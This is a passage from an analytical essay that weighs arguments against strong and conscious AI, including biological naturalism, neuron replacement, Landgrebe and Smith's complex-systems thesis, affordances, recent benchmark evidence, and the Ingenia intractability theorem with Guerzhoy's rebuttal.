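Seth thinks consciousness may require life, though some living things may not be conscious. He calls this view biological naturalism. Searle used the same term for his own view that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain's biology.

Seth begins by questioning whether the brain runs anything like a program. Programmers can move software between computers because engineers design hardware to keep the two separate, with constant error correction so that each 1 remains a 1. The brain has no such clean separation. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the activity that carries their signals also helps keep the cells alive. The brain may also depend on exactly when things happen, whereas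 only the order of steps matters in a Turing machine's computation.

Seth's positive case draws on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, what a person perceives is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. Some of the signals come from inside the body. Seth argues that the brain predicts these mainly to control things like blood pressure, and that emotions and moods are how this control feels.

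Each cell must also keep itself alive by continually rebuilding itself and maintaining its own boundary. A computer doesn't make or repair its own parts in this way. Seth suggests that the predictions underlying experience may be inseparable from this self-maintenance.

Seth plausibly explains why human experience has so much to do with the body. His case that only living things can have experiences is weaker. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but that would also be true if life were only how consciousness happened to arise on Earth. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trends, but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. He doesn't claim to have disproved functionalism, and he allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

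### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1995 Chalmers developed probably the strongest argument for functionalism. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips until the brain is all silicon. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the original neuron would have, so the person behaves normally throughout.

If silicon can't support consciousness, the person must lose it as their neurons are replaced. It could vanish all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would end a full mental life. Or it could fade gradually. Halfway through, the person would describe bright colours and sharp pains while having only faint experiences, and would be wrong about this without being confused or ill. Chalmers finds it much more plausible than either that the person's experience doesn't change.

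The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, replacing the material will change the person's experience, though the person may not notice. Block is right that the argument is not a proof. But a drawback of his answer is that it implies people could be badly wrong about their own present experience even when their brains were working properly.

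Other critics doubt that the chips could match the neurons they replace. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who gives the example of nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. If the chips can't match the neurons, the person's behaviour may change, and then we have less reason to expect their experience to stay the same. A functionalist might accept a rough match, since ordinary brains also change with age, temperature and alcohol. Nobody knows whether silicon could achieve even a rough match across a whole brain.

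Supporters of integrated information theory could accept Chalmers's conclusion if the chips were wired together like the neurons, because that might preserve the brain's causal structure. It is harder for them if one conventional computer gradually takes over the work of all the chips, because the theory then implies that most or all of the experience disappears while the behaviour stays the same. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) used variations on gradual replacement to criticise the theory's implications for conventional computers. He did not reject the theory altogether, and suggested waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious.

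*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a functionalist paper, responds directly to the work of Findlay and colleagues. It also helps with a problem Searle raised: almost anything counts as a computer under some description, even a pen, which could be described as running the program "Stay there". The paper proposes a way to find a system's organisation without relying on an observer's description. Two internal states count as the same if the system would behave identically from either one, whatever inputs it then received. Merging all such states leaves a map of the system's functional organisation. A network with loops and its unfolded version have the same map if all their future behaviour matches.

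This is a good answer to the objection that whether a system computes depends only on how an observer interprets it. But it doesn't show that systems with the same map have the same experiences, which integrated information theorists deny.

### What a program without a mind could do

All three principles allow both brains and computers to exist, because brains have the necessary causal powers, integration or life, and ordinary computers can exist without them. But the principles rule out only conscious programs, not capable ones, as Searle accepts. According to integrated information theory, a system with no integrated information (phi) could produce any pattern of inputs and outputs.

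For one of these principles to rule out strong AI in the sense of ability, someone would have to show that no unconscious process could produce a particular ability. The most intelligent animals also seem to have rich experiences, but this may be a result of the constraints under which they evolved. Albantakis describes simulations in which simple creatures, evolving under biological constraints, developed more integrated information when their environments were complex enough. She takes the results to explain why intelligence and consciousness go together in animals even though one can exist without the other.

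Seth allows that some kinds of intelligence may depend on biology in ways no computer could simulate well enough. He cites the biologist Michael Levin, who suspects that living material can achieve forms of competence that other materials cannot. Neither has identified an ordinary human ability that computers could not have for this reason.

Even conscious machines would still be possible on other hardware. Searle says that an artificial molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being could presumably think, and he allows the same for anything else with the right causal powers. On Seth's view, synthetic life could be conscious, and perhaps so could neurons grown in a laboratory and connected to a computer. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers. They propose to repeat their comparison with a model of a neuromorphic computer, whose parts work in parallel as neurons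 do, to see whether it forms one large complex or breaks into fragments as the 117-unit machine does.

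## Systems too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever match human intelligence, or even a crow's. Searle and the integrated information theorists, by contrast, allow that a program with no mind could do everything a person does. Landgrebe and Smith think the brain is too complex for anyone to capture in a mathematical model, and that computers can only run mathematical models. They accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they don't appeal to souls or undiscovered quantum processes.

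### The argument

The book's foreword gives the argument in a simplified form:

1. Strong AI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
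5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

It follows that strong AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A computer chip has billions of parts, but they would call it a "logic system" because equations and logic describe what it does. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists their seven marks of a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Such a system's parts and boundaries change over time. Different kinds of part affect each other in different ways, and several of the basic physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and its surroundings keep changing what it can do. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later, and it is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems.

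The principle limits computers because they can only run models. Brains escape it because they are complex systems themselves and, according to Landgrebe and Smith, do not work by running models. If the argument is sound, it rules out reaching strong AI by designing a mind, copying a brain or training on data, since each produces a mathematical model that runs on a computer. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), applies the argument to large language models and adds a discussion of practical know-how.

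### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it six thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will six thousand people who roll it once each.

In a non-ergodic process, the long-run average of a single run either differs from the average across many runs or doesn't exist. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and each player draws one coin and keeps tossing it. About half of all tosses are heads, but each player sees only heads or only tails, however long they play.

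Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

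After 100 rounds, the expected average is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. A player with 50 heads and 50 tails is left with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the stake, which is half a penny for every pound. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, so about 86% of players lose money. The average is high only because a few extremely lucky players win enormous sums.

The example shows that an average over many people can be a very poor guide to what happens to any one of them, but not that the process is hard to learn. Anyone with a record of a few hundred rounds could see that the factors are 1.5 and 0.6 and come up about equally often, and could then work out both growth rates. The coins from the bag are even easier to learn, since a player who sees the first toss knows how every later toss will land. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the wealth example does not generalise to real complex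 systems, so it would be unfair to treat it as their proof. But without it, they need some other reason to think that non-ergodic processes can't be learned.

### What happens when the data change

Their reason comes from the theory of machine learning. Developers train a system by adjusting it to reduce its average error on a set of examples, then use its error on those or similar examples to estimate how it will do on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as it was before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so new cases never come from the same distribution. They say there is therefore no guarantee that a system that does well in training will do well afterwards.

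But non-ergodicity is not the same as a change of distribution. In Peters's gamble, the players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the chances of multiplying it by 1.5 or 0.6 are the same in every round. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that the rules keep changing in ways that can't be inferred from the past.

Even then, a system with no guarantee of success can do well on new cases if they share enough structure with the old ones. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can drive in Lisbon, where the streets are unfamiliar and traffic keeps to the other side, because most of what they learned about cars and other drivers still applies. How much of the past carries over depends on the task, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't determine it.

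Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger when they discuss the theorems about what large neural networks can approximate. These theorems assume a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, and they leave open whether training would find a suitable network. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that network size isn't the limiting factor, which seems right, and that people cannot use the theorems to refute them.

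### Equations that nobody has

Deutsch's principle, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, seems to contradict them directly. They have three answers.

The principle is a conjecture, and modern physics supplies good models mainly for artificial or highly idealised situations. Even if the principle is true, a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, Landgrebe and Smith say the starting state is the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. Nobody can measure all this. Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody can obtain the equations and the starting state, not that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone knew them.

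This is a good argument against copying a particular brain particle by particle. But it makes their barrier a limit on what people can know, which is weaker than a law against thinking computers. It also doesn't rule out approximate copies, and Chalmers's emulation argument needs only those.

Simon makes a related distinction. To predict where a particular hurricane will come ashore, forecasters need an accurate model of that hurricane. To produce a realistic hurricane on a computer, they only need a model of how hurricanes in general behave, and such models exist. Similarly, uploading a particular person may require an accurate model of that person, but strong AI requires only a general one.

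Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. But this holds the machine to a higher standard than the person, because the original brain can't predict such an environment either. If a simulated mathematician responded to each new situation just as the real one would, it would be equally intelligent, even though neither could predict next year's stock prices.

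### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, wrote one of the most detailed replies to the book. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes the "Epistemic Cannot", the claim that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are currently known, from the "Logical Cannot", the claim that no such methods can exist. Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first.

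In their book, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility, and say that strong AI is impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, like solving the halting problem. They also compare it to a perpetual-motion machine. But they have no proof like Turing's and no law like the conservation of energy. They argue that modelling complex systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come.

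Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about what later generations will discover. The long struggle with turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, is some evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view. They describe turbulence as one of the simplest complex phenomena and report that the hopes raised by Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 papers were not fulfilled. But people have built aircraft, pumps and steam engines without solving turbulence, because engineers often need to know only how a system behaves overall.

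Rapaport's other main objection is that intelligence doesn't need perfect models. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a hot-air balloonist has no use for a description of every atom of gas in the balloon, and would find it distracting. People also work with partial models, and they misjudge emergencies, miss puns and crash cars. If self-driving cars had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, nobody would need a mathematical proof of their safety.

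As Simon explains Landgrebe and Smith's terms, an "adequate" model doesn't have to be perfect, but its predictions must be accurate enough for the task at hand. Landgrebe and Smith claim that adequate models of complex systems are out of reach, partly because the errors in any approximation grow exponentially. In a chaotic system, that is true of a forecast that is never updated. But a driver keeps checking the road and adjusting the steering, so small errors have little time to grow. A machine with sensors can do the same. The equations for three or more bodies attracting each other have no general exact solution, but Simon cites NASA's recent asteroid missions, DART and OSIRIS-REx, as evidence that people can usually find a good enough approximation when they want one badly enough.

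Rapaport also rejects the premise that emulating the brain is the only way to reach strong AI. Most AI researchers, he says, want to reproduce what people can do and would be happy to use a different method. Landgrebe and Smith consider other strategies in the book and reject them, but their conclusion depends on having covered every strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### How brains cope

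Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why brains can cope with a world too complex to model. A brain also has only a limited past to learn from, consisting of one person's life and whatever evolution built in. If the past were no guide to the future, a child's experience would be as useless as a computer's training data.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They don't explain how the brain does it. Being a complex system can't be enough, because hurricanes and boiling kettles are complex systems without intelligence. Something about how brains are organised must make the difference. If Landgrebe and Smith don't know what it is, they can't be sure that a computer couldn't have it.

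Simon poses a dilemma about whether people cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If coping means doing as well as one would with an adequate model, people mostly don't cope, and a machine doesn't have to either. If it means getting by with rough approximations, people do cope, but a machine might cope the same way. Computer models are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

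A defender could reply that intelligence somehow depends on the brain's own complexity, so a machine would have to be a complex system as well. Simon doubts that this would rule out computers. A neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and the process often gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never explores the rest, which makes it non-ergodic. A simple program such as the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours, can produce complicated behaviour. It is debatable whether these have all seven features, especially the interplay of physical forces, which Simon finds only by looking at forces inside the simulation. He adds that clusters of living brain cells in a laboratory would count as complex systems even if nothing on a computer did.

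Evolution also poses a problem for the claim that builders need a model, because it produced brains without any mathematical description of them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine remains a logic system no matter how its makers arrive at it. They also deny that anyone could engineer a new kind of intelligence from other complex systems. This second claim is hard to justify for living tissue from limits on mathematics alone, since farmers bred intelligent dogs for thousands of years without equations for a dog's brain.

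### Uses that nobody can list

A different argument from biology gives a more specific account of what organisms have and computers lack. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build it around affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or weigh down papers in a breeze. The argument runs roughly like this:

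1. A general intelligence has to find and exploit new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, because they depend on who is using it, for what purpose and in what situation.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot deal with them.
4. Organisms can, so they do something that no algorithm does.

Roli and colleagues think organisms manage this because they constantly make and repair themselves. An organism has needs, so some things are good for it and others bad, and it can choose its own goals. They think this requires neither consciousness nor a nervous system, and that bacteria have a basic form of it. Jaeger makes the same argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) and argues that artificial "agents" are not real agents. Seth uses self-maintenance to explain why living things have experiences, whereas Jaeger and Roli and colleagues use it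 to explain an ability. If their argument works, it counts against strong AI itself and not only against conscious machines.

The weak point is the step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them". Nobody can list all the products of two whole numbers, because there are infinitely many, but a short program can multiply any two. Roli and colleagues could reply that multiplication has a fixed rule and finding uses does not. But a program might need only a general model of how objects behave. From the facts that a screwdriver is stiff, thin and about as long as a hand, it could infer that the tip would fit under the lid of a tin, even if nobody had supplied that fact.

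Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, raised similar doubts. The person who started it asked why anyone would need to define a list of uses for a system that learns, since such systems are well known for reaching their goals in ways nobody predicted. Another objected to the paper's claim that the inputs to an algorithmic system completely determine its outputs, so that the system's own history contributes nothing. This person pointed out that a language model's weights are the product of its training, and that the text it is working on serves as a short-term memory. The comments are informal, and one is mostly abuse of the journal, but the point about memory is correct, because two networks with different training can respond very differently to the same input.

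Roli and colleagues illustrate their case with a riddle that looks like algebra but is solved by counting the closed loops in the digits, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. They use it to show that people can switch from one way of looking at a problem to another. The riddle is a good example of insight, but a program that receives the digits as an image also receives the loops, and nothing in the riddle shows that the program could not try counting them.

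The point about goals is harder to answer, because engineers give machines their goals. But strong AI, if defined by ability, doesn't obviously require a machine to have goals of its own. An employee with no interest in the company's aims can still break a project into steps, notice when a step is going badly and try something else. Roli and colleagues would have to show that a machine cannot do this well with goals given to it by engineers.

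### What the benchmarks show

The argument also leads Landgrebe and Smith to predict that machines will fail tests made of new material that developers have kept out of training and cannot optimise for, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. They think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) already makes this obvious. In that paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that the accuracy of "reasoning" models collapsed once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi exceeded a certain size. But the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle whose solution is in many textbooks. The models failed when the solution became too long, which is a different problem from novelty.

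High benchmark scores seem to count against the prediction, so Landgrebe and Smith review evidence that the scores are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Several developers' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor intended to limit such leakage. When it came out, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that longer and harder tasks explain some of the gap.

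Tests of AI models can give misleading results. When researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess its wording, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers.

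These audits are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but not all of the errors inflate them. Some of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions and so understate a model's ability. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis. An unreliable test can't establish whether an ability is present or absent. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models keep improving on tests designed to resist contamination, though more modestly, and that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully.

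Newer tests bear more directly on the prediction. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports 62.7% for that model on 3 September, using the standard software for connecting models to the games. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's memory-management features, but 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier results.

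The foundation does not publish the scored games, so the models had probably not seen them. Developers may still have trained their systems on similar games, and Landgrebe and Smith could call that optimising for the test. But such training helps with new games only if the system can carry over what it has learned, and Landgrebe and Smith say machines cannot do that when the distribution changes.

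Solutions to open problems in mathematics are even harder to explain by contamination, because no training data can contain a proof that nobody has found. Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved one of them, number 728, more or less autonomously, and that no earlier solution seemed to exist. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

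Landgrebe and Smith have a reasonable reply to this evidence. Games and mathematics have fixed rules, so success at them doesn't show that a machine could handle a workplace, a family or a war, where the rules change. With this reply they could keep the thesis about complex systems, but they would have to drop the broader prediction about sequences absent from training, since a new proof is such a sequence.

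Conversation is a better test of the thesis, because the book treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for strong AI. It says nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT came out a few months after the book. By July 2023 Rapaport thought it arguably produced such responses, though he agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that it didn't understand them.

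## Programs too hard to find

A program that thinks could exist and run on ordinary hardware without anyone ever being able to find it. A commenter in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* suggested that evolution may have hit on an extremely unlikely combination that gave us intelligence, and that "for P vs NP reasons we can't find it". Such a principle would only stop people from finding the program, since brains already have it and computers could run it.

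P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in P is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where finishing a grid seems to take trial and error. If P equals NP, trial and error is unnecessary, and there are also fast methods for planning the world's shipping routes, breaking the best encryption and finding proofs of theorems. Finding a mind's program is like solving a sudoku because testing a candidate program on examples is much easier than coming up with one.

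### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for this barrier in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as humans do, but they argue that finding it by machine learning is intractable. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions.

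Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a human might do in it, written as another string. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The goal is a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies this condition:

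Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The situation s is drawn at random, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. A program that picked behaviours at random would be right with probability |B_s| / |B|, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, because it only has to produce a suitable program with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

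Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours, a human might show 5 of them, and a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe. Random choice is right 5% of the time. If Ingenia's program has to beat chance by 1/n, where n is the number of bits, it has to be right 5.1% of the time, and the method for finding it could fail in 999 attempts out of 1,000. If finding even such a weak program is intractable, building a convincing mind from the same data must be harder.

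The theorem holds even if every program Ingenia considers runs quickly. The difficulty is entirely in finding the program, so the result is compatible with brains that think quickly and with few resources.

### The proof

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection to minds. The solver gets a number k and a supply of examples, each consisting of an n-bit string x and a single bit y. The solver also has a promise that one of these is true:

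- Perfect: some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
- Chance: no program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the extra term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so in the "chance" case no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the cases apart is NP-hard. A short program, like a good cipher, can produce data that look just like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program.

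Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve this puzzle:

1. Suppose Ingenia has such a method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat each x as a situation, each y as the human behaviour in that situation, and k as the limit on the program's length.
3. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

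In the "perfect" case, a program that meets Ingenia's goal exists, so each run finds one with probability at least δ(n). Even if δ(n) is only 1 in 100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. In the "chance" case, no good program of the permitted length exists. The answer is therefore almost always right. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, Ingenia's problem must be too.

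An NP-hard problem is intractable only if P and NP differ. Because Ingenia's method can make random choices, the proof must also assume that random choices don't make NP-hard problems easy. Most experts believe both claims, but nobody has proved either.

### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks like a mind. They expect it to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much it improves on earlier systems. They say this explains why systems that look human-like in casual tests fail more rigorous ones. The theorem also applies to building a mind in pieces, because engineers who could tractably build every piece and fit the pieces together would have a tractable way of building the whole.

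The theorem's low standard makes this account of present AI hard to accept. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot that replied sensibly even 1% of the time would beat chance by a wide margin. Existing chatbots do far better than that. If the theorem applied to conversations of ordinary length, its conclusion would already be false. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. But then we can't infer from it how hard it is to match people in the situations they meet, which have a limited size.

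They argue more convincingly against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They say an engineer could promise success only with a method that is bound to find the program in a realistic time. That is a fair objection to promising success, but people often succeed at searches that came with no guarantee, so the lack of one makes strong AI uncertain, not impossible.

### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

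In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but denies that this shows anything about human behaviour. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his rebuttal in 2026.

He points out that the proof never uses the fact that the examples come from humans. Replacing human behaviour with the labels on a set of pictures would not change any step. One of his examples is sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this by averaging the pixels, and a learner can easily find the rule from examples. If the proof showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would show the same for this trivial task.

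Guerzhoy traces the mistake to D, van Rooij and colleagues' symbol for the source of the examples. They informally describe D as the pattern of situations and behaviours found in humans, but in their proof it can be any source of examples that a fast program could generate. Ingenia's method might work very well on human data and still fail on a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed rules are hard to learn.

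Showing that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that any particular case of it is hard. Guerzhoy gives the example of the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false statements can all hold at once. The problem is NP-hard, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition involves only two statements. Someone who wants to show that a particular list is hard therefore has to examine that list.

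Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person playing chess almost always makes a legal move, so a learner can ignore every rule that predicts illegal ones. Photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects, unlike random dots. Guerzhoy mentions a possible defence, that the proof restricts the data to what a fast program could generate. He finds this defence implied in the original paper and in a post by its first author, Iris van Rooij. But fast programs can generate endless gibberish that no human would produce, so this restriction doesn't bring the proof much closer to human behaviour.

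The criticism also applies to the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Perfect data make Ingenia's job easier than an ordinary engineer's, but having to cope with any source of data makes it harder, possibly by far more. The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower bound for real engineers.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human ability, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions as problems grow. This is true of many of the results, but the conclusion is too sweeping. Banks rely on codes being hard to break, and nobody expects a cleverly trained network to break them. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post by a specialist, is more balanced.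 It describes a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while the codes remain unbroken.

### Inductive bias

Learning from a limited number of examples always depends on assumptions about the cases the learner hasn't seen. Suppose a rule takes three bits and gives a 0 or a 1, and a learner has seen the right answer for seven of the eight possible inputs. Two rules fit those seven answers, one giving 0 for the eighth input and the other giving 1. If every rule is equally likely, any guess will be right half the time, however clever the learner is. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show more generally that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than any other.

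Real learners do better because some rules are more common in the world than others. A learner does well when its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, suits the data. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so a network that learns to detect a whisker in one corner can detect it anywhere without separate examples for each position. In 2012 a network of this kind did far better than its rivals at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same random order, the detectors would lose most of their advantage.

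A proof that minds are unlearnable would have to show that no inductive bias is good enough for learning human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a suitable one, but says that nobody has proved this. He also says he hasn't proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, so his rebuttal leaves the question as open as it was before the theorem.

Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher. For instance, people can follow algorithms that scramble a message so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning might become much easier if the data included their working. If the data contain computer code for the algorithm, a learner could use it. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key that is not in the data,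 nobody can learn to predict the encrypted messages. But a human eavesdropper could not predict them either, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it lacks intelligence.

Any repair would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that everyone who makes claims about general intelligence faces this problem, because an agent can be general only relative to a range of tasks, a measure of success and a budget of time and computing power. He also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can stop a general agent from meeting the definition. But he points out that people, too, are good only at the kinds of task that their upbringing and surroundings prepared them for. Strong AI needs only to match people over a similar range. Majumdar's argument is therefore a reason to state the range precisely, but it gives no reason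 to think a machine couldn't cover it.

### More than behaviour

Even a sound version of the theorem would leave other routes open. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia any method, but give Ingenia only examples of behaviour as information about people. Someone copying a brain would also know about its neurons and connections, which could make the task much easier, as having the key does with a cipher. Reading a program out of a network may also be hard, though, and *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* examines that problem with similar mathematics.

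Ingenia also has to reproduce what humans would do, whereas strong AI, defined by ability, only has to do the work as well as humans do. A chess program can learn from whether it wins instead of copying a grandmaster's moves, and a program looking for mathematical proofs can learn from whether a checker accepts them. Learning from results isn't always easier than imitation, but it is a different problem, which the Ingenia theorem doesn't cover.

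### How evolution found brains

If finding a mind's program is intractable, someone has to explain how evolution found it. The Ingenia paper doesn't explain this, but *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper that shares three of its authors, considers a closely related question.

That paper begins with a puzzle about thinking. Choosing the best possible action in a complicated world is intractable in general, yet people usually choose reasonably well. Several theories explain this by saying that evolution gave us a mind that takes efficient shortcuts:

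- In resource-rationality, the mind makes the best use it can of limited time and computing power.
- In the adaptive toolbox theory, it has a set of quick rules of thumb, each suited to certain situations.
- In massive modularity, it consists of many specialised parts, each of which ignores most of the available information.

Rich and colleagues treat evolution's task as a search. Given a set of situations and a score for each action in each situation, evolution has to find a mind of the right type whose actions score well enough on average. They prove that this search is NP-hard for all three types. Finding a mind that considers every possible action and picks the best is easy, because its instructions are short, but that mind would take far too long to decide anything. The shortcuts make decisions easy to compute, but evolution then has the hard task of finding shortcuts that work.

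Rich and colleagues argue that a theorem about algorithms applies to evolution too, even though evolution doesn't aim at a goal or follow a fixed procedure. In their view, mutation and selection make up a random search, and random searches face the same limits as other tractable computation, so evolution can't avoid intractability. Adding cultural evolution doesn't help, they argue, because it faces the same limits.

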